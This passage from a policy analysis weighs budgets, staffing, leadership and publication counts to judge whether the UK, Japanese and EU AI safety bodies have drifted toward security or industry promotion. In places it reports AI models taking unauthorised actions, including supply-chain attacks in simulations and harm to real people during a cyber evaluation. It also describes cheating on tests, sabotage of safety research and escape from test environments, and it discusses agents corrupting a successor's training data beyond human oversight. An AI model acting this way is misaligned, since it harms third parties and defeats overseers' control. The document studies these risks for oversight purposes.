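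Besides funding the institute, the UK government has guaranteed it dedicated access to public computing power, which may not appear in the institute's budget. The same guarantee covers the Sovereign AI Unit, which supports British AI companies, so comparing the two bodies' computing power as well as their funding can indicate how the government balances safety against promoting the AI industry.

### The neighbouring lines in the October Budget

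The institute received only part of the AI money in the Budget. The table combines the Treasury's release with two later accounts, Professional Security (2026) and *Budget Bytes* (2026) by techUK, the technology industry's trade association. The last column classifies each line by its main purpose.

| Line | Amount | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £120 million | Safety and security |
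| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | Security |
| Centre for finding weaknesses in national computer systems (NERV) | £70 million | Security |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Security |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40 million | Security and loss of control |
| Sovereign AI | £140 million | Promotion |
| AI Pathfinder Fund, for work across government | £60 million | Promotion |
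| Local AI partnerships | £30 million | Promotion |
| AI Economics Institute | £23 million | Economic research |
| Advanced Chip Design Academy | £18 million | Promotion |
| AI Challenge Prize | £15 million | Promotion |

The four lines after the institute's total £335 million, nearly three times the institute's addition. The promotion lines total £263 million, more than twice the institute's addition. These sums are rough because the Cyber Shield includes a £25 million fund to support British companies, and part of the Sovereign AI money will buy products for AI security and assurance.

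Reports differ on Sovereign AI's funding. The Treasury announced £60 million for a fund that invests in companies and another £60 million for a scheme that buys their research. Four days later the Budget total was £140 million, according to Professional Security, and techUK attributed £80 million of it to the buying scheme. The later total is the better one to use. Professional Security also reported £154 million for cyber defences. That figure may include the Cyber Shield and the NERV centre, so adding all three could count the same money twice.

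The security lines mostly paid for new bodies and tools outside the institute. This can be a sensible division of labour, since a specialist laboratory can watch for biological threats while the institute concentrates on whether AI models help people create them. But the National Agentic Security Unit overlaps with the institute's founding work on loss of control. It will investigate and respond to "rogue agentic incidents", such as an AI agent that breaks into a company's systems without anyone's instruction. An outsider can check whether the government has split this work or moved it by looking for continuing research on loss of control at the institute.

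The biosecurity laboratory will also receive up to £200 million in credits for using AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic, more than the £165 million in public money for the whole biosecurity initiative. Credits cost a company less than cash, and the laboratory is separate from the institute. Still, the government will depend on gifts from companies whose models it tests, which could make ministers more reluctant to criticise those companies.

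techUK's requests before the Budget included more funding for the institute. Healey therefore did not have to overcome opposition from the industry's main trade association, which makes the £120 million weaker evidence of commitment than a levy on AI developers would have been.

Earlier budget lines help to show whether the October Budget was unusual. Funding for promotion was already well ahead of funding for safety before ministers began talking about human control. The institute's £240 million was part of £2 billion for carrying out the AI Opportunities Action Plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The plan is mainly about growth, but counting the whole £2 billion as promotion would misclassify the safety money within it. DSIT reported that its Sovereign AI Unit opened in November 2025 with up to £500 million. UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of research,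 had £1.6 billion for AI over the same four years as the institute's settlement, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*.

Security spending outside the institute was also growing before the Budget. In January 2026 the government set out plans to spend £210 million on protecting public services from cyber-attacks (Computer Weekly, *UK government to spend £210m on public sector cyber resilience*, 2026). That is more than three years of the institute's planned budget.

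### Japan's sudden increase

J-AISI received ¥380 million in Japan's supplementary budget for fiscal 2024 and ¥8.8 billion in the fiscal 2025 supplementary budget, a 23-fold increase, according to a Cabinet Office paper. At the paper's exchange rate of about ¥200 to the pound, this funding rose from £1.9 million to £44 million, or from about 3% to two-thirds of the British institute's £66 million a year.

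A Japanese supplementary budget adds money to the ordinary budget during the year, so neither amount guarantees funding in later years. In December 2025, a committee of the governing Liberal Democratic Party asked for stable yearly grants from the Cabinet Office and the industry ministry. In April 2026, the Cabinet Office still listed stable funding as something to examine. A smaller sum in the ordinary budget would be a stronger commitment than another large supplement.

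Some of the ¥8.8 billion is for work outside J-AISI. The Cabinet Office planned to use the money to develop tests of AI systems' Japanese output, guidelines for AI agents, and ways to evaluate advanced models before release. It also planned to pay the research institute AIST to study the safety of robots that work alongside people. Under *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026), the plan for part of the work by the industry ministry, METI, the Cabinet Office transfers money to METI, which gives a grant to the agency that hosts J-AISI, and that agency hires private companies. Adding up the budgets along this chain would count the same money several times.

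The ministry gave openly promotional reasons for strengthening J-AISI. It wanted Japanese companies to use and develop more AI, and private investment to rise. In the April paper, the Cabinet Office proposed a similar purpose for J-AISI itself, which was to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI by supplying the knowledge and technology for trustworthy AI. Only one of the three missions it listed was about preventing harm to people and threats to national security. The other two were the spread of good AI products and the competitiveness of Japanese industry.

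But most of what the ministry planned to buy is safety work. It wanted a guide and a testing tool for advanced systems such as AI agents, three data sets, a program for evaluating models, and a scheme for certifying AI systems. The planned tests cover bias, false information and leaks of private data as well as security. If the work goes ahead, the cabinet's omission of "broader appropriateness" from its second AI plan is less likely to be a sign that J-AISI has dropped tests of bias. The schedule runs to March 2027, after which outsiders can check whether J-AISI has published the tests.

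Certification comes closest to promotion, because Japanese companies could use a certificate to sell their products. It could also serve safety if unsafe products fail certification. The proportion of applicants that fail would be a useful indicator once the scheme exists.

A lack of money also explains some of J-AISI's earlier record. The Cabinet Office wrote that the institute had mainly produced guides for companies because it was short of staff and funds, and that it had not examined models for hidden backdoors or deliberate malfunctions. If J-AISI begins such tests in 2027, it will be because it has resources it lacked before.

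### The ratio of safety money to promotion money

Japan's industry ministry reportedly budgeted about ¥1.23 trillion for chips and AI in fiscal 2026. J-AISI's budget of ¥380 million is about 0.03% of that. The two figures come from different years, and comparing other figures gives very different results.

| Money for J-AISI | Money for promotion | Ratio | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¥380 million, fiscal 2024 | ¥1.23 trillion, fiscal 2026 | 0.03% | Years differ; the larger figure includes chips |
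| ¥8.8 billion, fiscal 2025 | ¥1.23 trillion, fiscal 2026 | 0.7% | Same problems, with a smaller gap in years |
| ¥8.8 billion, fiscal 2025 | Over ¥400 billion for AI in the same economic package | At most 2.2% | The larger figure may include J-AISI's money |

The highest ratio is about 70 times the lowest. The last ratio is the fairest comparison because both amounts come from the same package. Promotion received far more money than J-AISI by every ratio, but this does not show that Japan neglects safety, since a chip factory costs much more than a testing laboratory and other ministries also pay for safety work. A low ratio is not a sign of drift either, because Japan combined safety with competitiveness from the start.

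A falling ratio would be more informative, but only if an outsider compared the same two budget lines each year. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said in December 2025 that the government would invest more than ¥1 trillion in AI measures for the time being. If that money continues while J-AISI's supplement ends, the ratio will fall sharply even though J-AISI's written mandate is unchanged.

### The EU and other governments

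The EU AI Office reportedly began with €46.5 million in set-up funding, which cannot serve as a yearly baseline. The better measure is the European Commission's annual spending on supervising general-purpose models, including any salaries it pays from its general staff budget. That figure would also show whether funding keeps pace with the wider powers the Commission proposed in the Digital Omnibus.

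The way the French and German institutes are organised makes a single budget total hard to interpret. The four member bodies of France's INESIA had their own budgets before it existed. A rise in the budget of one member, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, could pay for evaluating AI models or for protecting ministries from hackers. The budgets of the BSI and the BNetzA pose the same problem for Germany's institute, at least until the government decides on the institute's permanent form.

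Singapore's Digital Trust Centre was already doing research when the government gave it the role of a safety institute, so its total budget may include older projects. In India, money may go to the universities and other partners in the safety institute's network. For South Korea, the relevant figure is the safety institute's own budget, not the government's total for AI research.

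## Staff numbers, hiring and leadership

Staff counts for AI safety bodies are easy to misread. In May 2026, a New York Times article carried by The Indian Express reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had roughly 100 employees. A month earlier, Japan's Cabinet Office had put the institute's staff at 200 or more as of September 2025, including 90 specialists, with a target of 300. Putting the two totals in one series would suggest that the institute had lost half its staff in eight months.

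The AI Security Institute had "approximately 200 staff", over 100 of them technical, according to its June 2026 job advertisement, *Director AISI*. The newspaper probably counted only the technical staff, which would explain the gap. The mistake is easy to make because the institute's website that month gave a number for its technical staff but none for its policy, operations and strategy teams.

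| Date | Number | Who is counted |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | 14 | Researchers in the Frontier AI Taskforce |
| Months after October 2023 | 23 more | New researchers |
| September 2025 | 200 or more | All staff, including 90 specialists |
| May 2026 | Roughly 100 | "Employees", probably only technical ones |
| June 2026 | About 200 | All staff, including over 100 technical |

The starting figure comes from a ministry's written answer, published as Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*. The figure of 23 recruits comes from the AI Security Institute's *Third progress report*. The number of technical staff has therefore grown about sevenfold since the taskforce. The total hardly changed between September 2025 and June 2026, which fits DSIT's plan for a flat budget.

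Web pages can also be out of date. One AI Security Institute page listed "over 30 technical staff" alongside news from February 2026, when the true figure was about three times as high. In October 2026 the Institute's home page still described it as part of DSIT, although ministers had ordered its transfer in July and UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) had called DSIT "now scrapped" in August. Analysts should record the date of the staff count, which may be much earlier than the date of the web page.

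### What staff can reveal

A government can rename a safety body faster than it can change its staff. At the AI Security Institute, for example, applicants for technical jobs submit a CV and a written statement, take one or two skills tests and then have two to four interviews. Permanent contracts are also an instalment cost in Quek's sense. A change in staff is therefore better evidence than a new name that a government means what it says.

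A secondment, in which another organisation lends an employee for a fixed period, is a weaker commitment than a permanent hire because the person goes back. Where secondees come from can still be a sign of mission drift. If most of an institute's secondees come from intelligence agencies, they bring those agencies' knowledge and probably some of their priorities. Secondees from an industry ministry could similarly shift the institute towards promoting industry.

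The share of technical specialists indicates whether a body can test AI models itself or has to rely on others, but not what the specialists work on. If 20 researchers who study loss of control leave an institute and 20 hacking experts replace them, the total headcount and the technical share stay the same even though the work has changed. To detect this, an outsider needs staff numbers by team or a dated series of job advertisements.

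### Japan's order to double the staff

The Japanese cabinet's December 2025 order to immediately double J-AISI's staff of about 30 was unusually specific. Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025) reports that members of an expert panel had asked for numerical targets for the public's use of AI and for investment in it. The government refused, saying it was too early, but kept the staffing instruction.

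Other politicians and officials set different targets.

| Source of the target | Date | Size | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee of the governing Liberal Democratic Party | 19 December 2025 | 60 | As soon as possible |
| Prime Minister Takaichi | 19 December 2025 | 200, as in Britain | None |
| Cabinet, first AI plan | 23 December 2025 | About double | Immediately |
| Cabinet Office roadmap | 7 April 2026 | 60, then 100 | Fiscal 2026, then fiscal 2028 |
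| Cabinet, second AI plan | 14 July 2026 | More technical experts | None |

The doubling did not happen at once. In a sponsored interview with Mynavi News in February 2026, Kenji Hiramoto, then J-AISI's secretary general, said the institute had about 20 full-time staff and about 10 who also held posts elsewhere. In April the Cabinet Office still gave a total of 31, including people who also held other posts. It had begun asking ministries for secondees only in mid-February and wanted them to arrive between April and July.

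It is unclear whether the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) reached 60 staff after that. Neither the cabinet's July 2026 plan nor the slides J-AISI published that month contains a headcount. The roadmap gives the government until the end of March 2027 to reach 60, so a lower number in summer 2026 would show a delay but would not mean the government had missed its commitment.

The Cabinet Office planned for 13 secondees from the ministries. They would bring J-AISI's staff from 31 to 44, leaving it 16 short of its target of 60 even if nobody left. The secondees were to stay for one to two years, so the earliest arrivals could leave in April 2027, just after the deadline for reaching the target.

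Shared posts complicate the target further. If each person in a shared post works one day a week for J-AISI, its 20 full-time and 10 shared staff are equivalent to 22 full-time staff. Adding 30 more shared posts would double the headcount to the target of 60, but would increase working time by only 27%, to the equivalent of 28 full-time staff.

The skills requested are better evidence of J-AISI's direction than the total. Takaichi had told her ministers to gather people from government, industry and universities and to do everything possible for AI security, but only 3 of the 13 secondees would work on security and defence. Five, the largest group, would work on safety guidelines in fields such as health care, robotics, finance and education, and on data quality and certification. Three more would manage the organisation, one would work with foreign institutes, and one would survey how people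 use AI, including improper uses.

This plan is inconsistent with a shift to security alone. However, J-AISI was separately recruiting AI engineers, mainly researchers, and the Cabinet Office did not specify what they would work on. If most of them test models for hacking skills, the balance between security and other work could be quite different.

Changes in J-AISI's structure are harder to interpret. Its secretariat had six teams in February, but its July slides show three: strategy and planning, evaluation and research, and security. The separate standards team that Hiramoto described in February may have become part of another team. Without staff numbers for each team, the change does not show that security gained people.

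J-AISI has also had close ties to industry from the start. Akiko Murakami, its executive director since 2024, came from IBM Japan and the insurer Sompo, where she is still a senior executive. Her background therefore can't count as evidence that the institute later shifted toward promoting AI.

### The EU AI Office and the shared institutes

The New York Times reported on 27 September 2026 that roughly 40 people worked in the AI Office's safety unit. That number is more useful for detecting mission drift than the office's total staff, which could grow entirely through hiring people to help companies adopt AI.

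The AI Office unit's 40 staff are few for the work of evaluating models and supervising their makers. The British institute has more than twice as many technical staff and no duty to enforce a law. The comparison is rough because other units of the AI Office can share the legal work, and some of the 40 may be lawyers or administrators. A single count can't show whether the unit is growing, but it is a useful baseline for a later count, especially if the Digital Omnibus gives the office more systems to supervise.

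An early headcount for Germany could mislead in the other direction. The institute begins with existing capacity at two authorities, so its first staff may be people who were already doing similar work there. Pralle and colleagues list the institute's financial flexibility among the unresolved questions and connect pay to the choice of a permanent legal form. Existing bodies also took on the role in France and Singapore, so an outsider should ask how many new posts they created and how much time their existing staff spend on AI safety.

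### Who has led the British institute

| Person | Post | Period | Earlier career |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ian Hogarth | Chair | From 2023 | Technology investor |
| Oliver Ilott | Founding director | Until August 2025 | Civil servant in the prime minister's office |
| Adam Beaumont | Interim director | Autumn 2025 to August 2026 | Chief AI officer at GCHQ |
| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer | Until September 2026 | Head of the governance team at OpenAI |
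| Henry de Zoete | Director | From August 2026 | Government adviser, entrepreneur and investor |
| Nate Burnikell | Chief strategy officer | From August 2026 | Deputy director of the institute's research unit |

Beaumont's appointment attracted the most attention because it brought in an official from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, saw it as a step away from safety and toward security and defence. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* said more cautiously that it appeared to cement the institute's focus on national security.

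The appointment fits the change of name eight months earlier, but it is weak evidence of a move away from safety. The institute already had links with GCHQ when it was a taskforce. GovConExec's *Academic, Industry Experts Join UK AI Taskforce Advisory Board* reports that GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, joined the taskforce's advisory board alongside Yoshua Bengio. In June 2026 the board still included both national security leaders and AI researchers, including Bengio.

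At GCHQ, Beaumont managed both the risks and the opportunities of AI and helped speed up its responsible adoption by the intelligence community, according to his official biography, *Adam Beaumont*.

He stayed for less than a year before returning to GCHQ. Ministers then chose de Zoete as permanent director rather than another intelligence official, which suggests they were not seeking a lasting link to intelligence at the top. De Zoete had led the work to set up the institute as Rishi Sunak's AI adviser, according to the official biography *Henry De Zoete*. Trendall (2026), in *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*, reports that he had also advised a Conservative education secretary and worked for the campaign to leave the European Union. A Labour government's appointment of one of the institute's Conservative-era founders suggests continuity with its original purpose.

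De Zoete's career also raises the question of whether he will steer the institute toward promotion. He has invested in over a hundred start-ups and was the government's adviser on both investment and AI from March to August 2026. A history of investing does not show that he will steer it that way. To avoid a conflict of interest, Hogarth sold his stake in Anthropic after joining the institute. A public declaration of de Zoete's holdings would show whether any of them could create a similar conflict.

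Burnikell provides more direct continuity. He was head of safety in the original taskforce and later led the institute's technical research and evaluation teams, according to his official biography, *Nate Burnikell*. The AI Security Institute called de Zoete and Burnikell its "Directors" in the letter to the prime minister that it published in November 2026, but both had been in post since August.

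Leung's departure as chief technology officer has little to do with policy. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) gives personal circumstances as the reason. She stayed on as vice-chair and also became security adviser to the government's pro-growth AI Taskforce. She had already combined work at the institute with advising the prime minister, so the connection between AI safety work and promoting AI is not new. Leaving her technical post empty would be a stronger sign of mission drift.

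A similar connection existed one level higher. After leaving the institute, Ilott became responsible for both it and "AI opportunities" at DSIT, according to the official biography *Ollie Ilott*, so one official oversaw both the people who tested AI and the people who promoted it. An outsider could look for signs that this affected the tests, such as delayed publication of an unfavourable result, but the arrangement is not evidence of interference.

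The director also has less control over the research than the title suggests. Under the arrangement in the June advertisement, the director and the chief research officer lead the institute as equals, with the director in charge of policy, national security and operations, and the chief research officer in charge of scientific direction. A director from an intelligence agency suits the director's responsibilities and may change the research little. A new chief research officer who had worked only on cyber-attacks would be stronger evidence that the research was changing.

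### What job advertisements can add

The government's advertisement for the director asked for a strong understanding of AI and its security risks, or the ability to learn quickly, but did not require experience in intelligence. Most of the other requirements concerned leadership, difficult decisions and relationships with government and industry. The description of the institute's research listed cyber-attacks, chemical and biological risks, alignment, control and societal resilience, so loss of control was still part of the work. Bias had been absent since Kyle's letter.

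The government expected the new director to stay for at least three years but stated that this was not a contractual term, so the commitment is weaker than it first appears.

Job advertisements from 2026 cannot show whether recruitment changed after the renaming in February 2025. That would require copies of the vacancy list from before and after the change, sorted by team and subject. Thian's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* interprets the new name and the criminal misuse team as a shift from reliable and ethical AI to fighting crime. The new team alone does not establish that shift. Work on crime may have displaced some of the older research if managers moved researchers from other teams, but that research could continue as before if the institute recruited new people for the team.

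Even a good series of job advertisements can make a subject look more important than it is, because a body may advertise the same post several times if nobody suitable applies. Advertisements for general AI engineers are also ambiguous, because the same engineer could build tests for bias or for hacking.

### Understaffing or drift

A body that lacks the staff for a task may still intend to do it. Its next round of hiring usually shows whether it does. An institute with no experts on loss of control was probably understaffed if it advertises for some as soon as it has money. If it instead fills ten posts in cybersecurity and none on loss of control, its managers have made a choice, though they may have had a good reason.

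For J-AISI, the evidence mostly points to the shortage of staff and money that the Cabinet Office described. J-AISI relied on others for some of its technical work. The National Institute of Informatics made a data set for safer Japanese-language models, which J-AISI supplied to other countries under its own name. J-AISI also paid NEC and other companies to build an automatic testing tool. Publications under J-AISI's name are therefore poor evidence of how much its own staff can do.

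The British institute's technical staff grew from 14 in 2023 to 90 by September 2025. Kyle removed bias from its focus during that growth, so understaffing does not explain the change. A shortage of experts in a particular field could still hold back some of its other work, because the institute competes for staff with companies that pay far more. Apart from senior leaders, its staff can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many turned down offers worth millions of dollars from AI companies to work there.

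The limit on individual pay may be a bigger obstacle to hiring than the total budget. If 100 technical staff all earned the maximum, their salaries and pension contributions of 28.97% would cost about £19 million a year before payroll taxes. That is less than a third of the planned £60 million a year, which also has to cover computing, research grants and the other 100 staff. Japan's governing party saw the same problem and asked that J-AISI be free to pay experts more than ordinary civil servants. If either government raised the limit for cyber experts but not for researchers who study loss of control, that would show its priorities more clearly than the total number of staff does.

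## Published evaluations and research

Publications are the part of a safety body's work that outsiders can examine directly. An analyst can sort them by subject and compare the mix before and after a suspected change of mandate. They are harder to fake than slogans because staff have to do a study before the body can publish it. But the body chooses what to release and may keep its most sensitive results secret.

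### How to code a list of publications

Coding a publication means giving it one label from a fixed list. Six labels cover most arguments about drift: cyber, chemical and biological, loss of control, social harms, standards, and guidance for adopters (organisations that want to use AI). The British institute's publications need two more: crime, which ministers added to its remit in 2025, and safeguards, for work on whether a model's protections can withstand misuse of any kind. A "general" label covers tools, partnerships and anything that deals with several subjects equally.

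The coders should follow the same rules throughout:

1. Save a dated copy of the whole list first, because an institute can delete or retitle entries.
2. Label each item by the question it answers, whatever the setting of the experiment or the words in the title.
3. If an item gives equal weight to two or more subjects, label it general.
4. Count a study once, even if it appears as a paper, a blog post and a joint report with another country.
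5. Hide the dates from the coders, so that their expectations about the change cannot affect their choices.

Three titles from the AI Security Institute (AISI) blog show how the rules work. "Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities" is clearly cyber. "GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations" is labelled loss of control because the researchers were measuring how often the model took unauthorised actions. The title also suggests cyber, since a supply-chain attack reaches its victim through software or services the victim relies on. "Advancing AI voice security with ElevenLabs" is labelled general because its summary gives equal weight to security and the societal implications of voice systems.

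Two people should code the list separately and then compare their labels. Simple agreement is misleading, because two coders who guessed would still agree on some items. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

In an invented example, two coders sort 50 titles into "cyber" and "other". Each puts 20 under cyber, and they agree on 42 of the 50, or 84%. They would agree on 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 52% by chance. Kappa is then (0.84 − 0.52) ÷ 0.48, or 0.67, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The coders should discuss the eight titles they disagreed on and report how the result changes if all eight are put in the other category.

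Unpublished work is harder to track. In September 2026 the Cabinet Office said that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. The institute published its own post on the model on 28 September, so for a time outsiders knew of the test only from a press statement.

Secrecy also varies by subject. The institute was testing models for chemical and biological abilities by May 2024, but it published no blog post devoted to them until October 2026. The delay isn't evidence of neglect, since detailed results could help someone make a weapon, but it means that published lists probably understate how much of the institute's work concerns security. A member of parliament could ask ministers how many evaluations the institute ran on each subject, which would show the balance without disclosing the results.

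### The British institute before and after its new name

The sample below consists of the 97 posts listed on the institute's blog from 5 February 2024 to 26 October 2026. A complete count would include every research paper. One coder, who could see the dates, labelled the posts from their titles and one-line summaries, and no second coder has checked the labels. The middle column covers the year after the government renamed the institute on 14 February 2025, when many posts would still have come from earlier projects.

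| Subject | Before the renaming | First year after | 14 February to 26 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Chemical and biological | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Loss of control | 2 | 7 | 11 |
| Social harms | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Crime | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Standards | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Guidance for adopters | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| General | 17 | 14 | 11 |
| Total | 25 | 33 | 39 |

The share of the institute's posts about loss of control rose from 8% before the renaming to 21% in the following year and 28% after that, which suggests that the institute did not narrow its work to crime and cyber-attacks. The institute published a test of whether AI systems can copy themselves without help, several studies of how to monitor AI agents that might sabotage their users' work, and a study of whether models would sabotage AI safety research.

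The result holds under a stricter reading of the labels. Four of the eleven recent posts on loss of control have a strong cyber element: the Astra simulations, a report on an incident during a cyber test, a study of models that cheat in cyber tests, and a benchmark for whether agents can break out of the closed environments researchers run them in. Counting all four as cyber would give 13 posts on cyber and 7 on loss of control in eight months, still as many on loss of control as in the whole of the previous year.

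Some posts also arise from the same event. During one of the institute's routine cyber evaluations in 2026, AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute published a report on the incident and later an analysis of why the model, Mythos 5, had behaved that way. Both posts count as loss of control, but they reflect the incident more than a decision about the institute's priorities.

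The share of posts about security (cyber, chemical and biological, crime and safeguards) also grew, from 8% before the renaming to 21% in the next year and 33% in the latest period. Security and loss of control could both gain share because 17 of the 25 early posts were general, such as progress reports, partnerships, joint evaluations of models and testing methods. Social harms rose from 8% to 12% and then fell to 5%. The fall, from four posts in a year to two in eight months, is in the direction critics would expect but is too small to be strong evidence.

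The early sample has only eight posts with a subject of their own, so the institute's first technical blog post, from May 2024, is a better baseline. It reported results on cyber, chemical, biological and agent capabilities and on safeguards. It did not list societal impacts, one of the four areas in the founding paper. This supports Peter Kyle's claim that the renaming "won't change" the institute's work, at least for the tests the institute was publishing nine months before the change of name.

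No title or summary in the list concerns bias or discrimination, before or after the renaming, so when Kyle ruled out bias as a focus, he seems to have stopped planned work more than published work. But the institute published its first post on how AI could enable future crimes within five months of the announcement, and one on child sexual abuse material in December 2025. These posts closely match the minister's instruction and have no counterpart in the earlier list.

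The research agenda of May 2025 is also consistent with the count. UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute sets out research roadmap* lists the priorities as cyber-attacks, keeping AI under human control, preventing societal disruption, and the influence of AI on people's opinions. The AI Security Institute limited its list to the most critical risks in which governments have a role, meaning those that could cause severe and widespread harm and threaten national security. That standard would cover an AI system that escapes control, but probably not a chatbot that gives slightly worse advice to some groups than to others. The institute added that the list might change.

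### Persuasion, grants and the Trends Report

The institute's studies of persuasion are the clearest sign that it kept working on social harms after changing its name. Its 2023 founding paper included manipulation among those harms. In September 2025 the institute published a large study of whether chatbots inform or mislead voters who use them for political information. In December the journal *Science* published the institute's experiments on what makes conversational AI persuasive.

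Persuasion also matters to security, because a hostile state could use it to spread propaganda. A coder who classifies it as security would find even less work on social harms in the list. The work that followed is harder to reclassify, because the problems it covers can arise without a hostile user. In April 2026 the institute published a study of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear, and in June it published a test of whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked.

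Only one post comes close to promoting AI adoption. In February 2026 the institute reported on a pilot study, done alongside the government's new Future of Work Unit, of how much AI raises workers' productivity. A single pilot is weak evidence of a shift in mission, and ministers can use productivity figures to plan for job losses as well as to encourage adoption.

Grants also show what an institute wants people to study, and they cost money. The institute opened its grants for "systemic" AI safety, which concern risks to society and infrastructure, in October 2024. It announced 20 winners in April 2025, seven weeks after the renaming, so it went through with a programme designed under its old name. But it presented the winners under the title "Strengthening AI resilience", matching the new vocabulary on its website.

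The £5 million Challenge Fund came later and offers up to £200,000 per project, enough for at least 25 projects. The minister for AI, Feryal Clark, and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, described it differently in Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. Clark said the fund would remove barriers to adoption and help AI to raise productivity. Hogarth said it would pay for research on misuse, human oversight of autonomous systems and society's resilience. He called alignment and oversight two of the main open questions in technical AI safety. Someone who coded only the minister's words would classify the fund as promoting AI, although the research it invites is mostly on safety and security. The list of funded projects would show how much money went to each purpose.

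Funding for alignment has grown. In its description of its research areas, the AI Security Institute mentioned more than £15 million in grants. In February 2026, after new partners joined, the Alignment Project announced its first 60 projects and a total of £27 million. Because partners provided part of the money, the increase is only partly a British decision. Still, the institute committed staff time and its name to a programme on whether AI systems behave as people intend, a year after critics said it had given up on that subject.

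AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, was the institute's first public assessment of trends across its tests of advanced models since November 2023, in areas "critical to national security and public safety". It pools results from before and after the institute was renamed, so it is useful for learning what models can do but not for detecting a change in the institute's priorities. In the UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the minister Kanishka Narayan added a promotional purpose to the technical work by saying that the evidence would help to unlock the benefits of AI for growth.

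Academic conference papers could provide a second sample, which ministers are less likely to influence. The institute presented ten papers in December 2025 at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. AISI (2025) described their subjects as ranging from misuse safeguards to emerging risks of loss of control. Reviewers outside government decide which papers the conference accepts, so an analyst would have to allow for the reviewers' preferences as well as the institute's.

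### The letter of 29 November 2026

The institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November 2026, and his office published the letter the next day. According to The Straits Times, the directors warned that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", which might lead to serious harm, though they were far from certain of this.

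The directors were concerned that AI companies increasingly use AI to build AI. If a model can do research, it can help make a better model, which can do more research. AISI's *Technical primer*, published alongside the letter, reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for the point at which this process needs no human intervention. They wrote that this prospect had "come a lot closer in recent months".

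The fullest summary of their evidence is in the Russian edition of the business magazine Inc. According to Inc. Russia, the directors drew on three years of the institute's research, on data from OpenAI and Anthropic, and on the work of independent organisations. They gave these figures:

- At Anthropic, the company's Claude models did most of the work in 26% of research tasks in August 2026, under human supervision. In February the share was below 1%.
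- AI played a substantial part in more than 90% of Anthropic's research work, although the company had not yet recorded any fully autonomous development of a new model.
- At OpenAI, the average researcher oversaw almost six eight-hour days of work by AI agents every day, against about half a day at the start of the year.
- In September, OpenAI's use of agents would have cost about twice as much as its researchers' pay, at the prices it charges customers and leaving out shares given to staff.

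The directors thought that this could speed up progress considerably as early as 2027. They saw a danger even without full automation. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to hand some of the checking to other AI systems. An error that those systems miss could then affect the next generation of models. For example, an AI agent may introduce a flaw into the data used to train its successor, and another AI system may approve the data. Nobody may notice until the new model behaves oddly.

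They also warned that governments may learn of new abilities too late. Companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some. An institute that tests models shortly before release would then be examining systems that had already been doing research for some time.

A letter summarized in HeadTopics' *KI-Watchdog warnt vor selbstentwickelnden Nachfolgern* said that existing safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems. According to the summary, there is also no known way to guarantee that a model always acts as its developers intend.

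The directors cautioned that they did not know when AI development would speed up, or by how much. Shortages of computing power and new training data could slow it down, as could the models' inability to interpret ambiguous results without help. Much of the directors' evidence came from the companies' own assessments, which weakens it, because a company may have reasons to exaggerate what its models can do and the institute could not fully check the figures.

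Developers currently decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, and outsiders often cannot verify that developers keep to their own limits. The institute therefore planned to publish draft voluntary industry standards within weeks, covering monitoring of advanced models, openness about automated research, and risk management.

This letter is hard to reconcile with the view that the institute had narrowed its work to crime and cyber-attacks. The directors chose to write to the prime minister mainly about loss of control, which can happen without a criminal or hostile state. Burnham then made human control of AI the basis of his international policy. A body that now dealt only with security would have had more obvious subjects that month, such as the cyber-attack that had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline the week before. Burnham said there was evidence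 that AI had assisted that attack.

The letter also followed earlier work on the same subject. Before the renaming, the institute had paid Epoch AI, a research organisation, to interview AI researchers about the automation of their work. According to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*, a speaker in a House of Lords debate in January 2026 said the institute's research focuses included tracking abilities that would test the limits of human control. In May the institute published a report on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee.

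In the primer, AISI also explained that faster progress could lead sooner to abilities useful for cyber-attacks or biological misuse, and could leave too little time to measure those abilities and develop protections. The letter therefore shows that the institute kept loss of control within its scope and sees it as connected to security. It provides no evidence that work on bias has resumed.

How much the letter harmed the institute is debatable. The institute needs companies to let it test their models, and in September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest one. A public warning about how these companies work could make cooperation harder. But Burnham spoke to Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis on 28 November, the day before the letter's date, so they may have known what was coming. Ministers had been talking about loss of control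 for weeks, so the warning was welcome in government.

### Whether new capabilities explain the cyber work

The institute published no posts mainly about cyber in the year after it changed its name, then published nine between February and October 2026. One explanation is that models had become much better at hacking.

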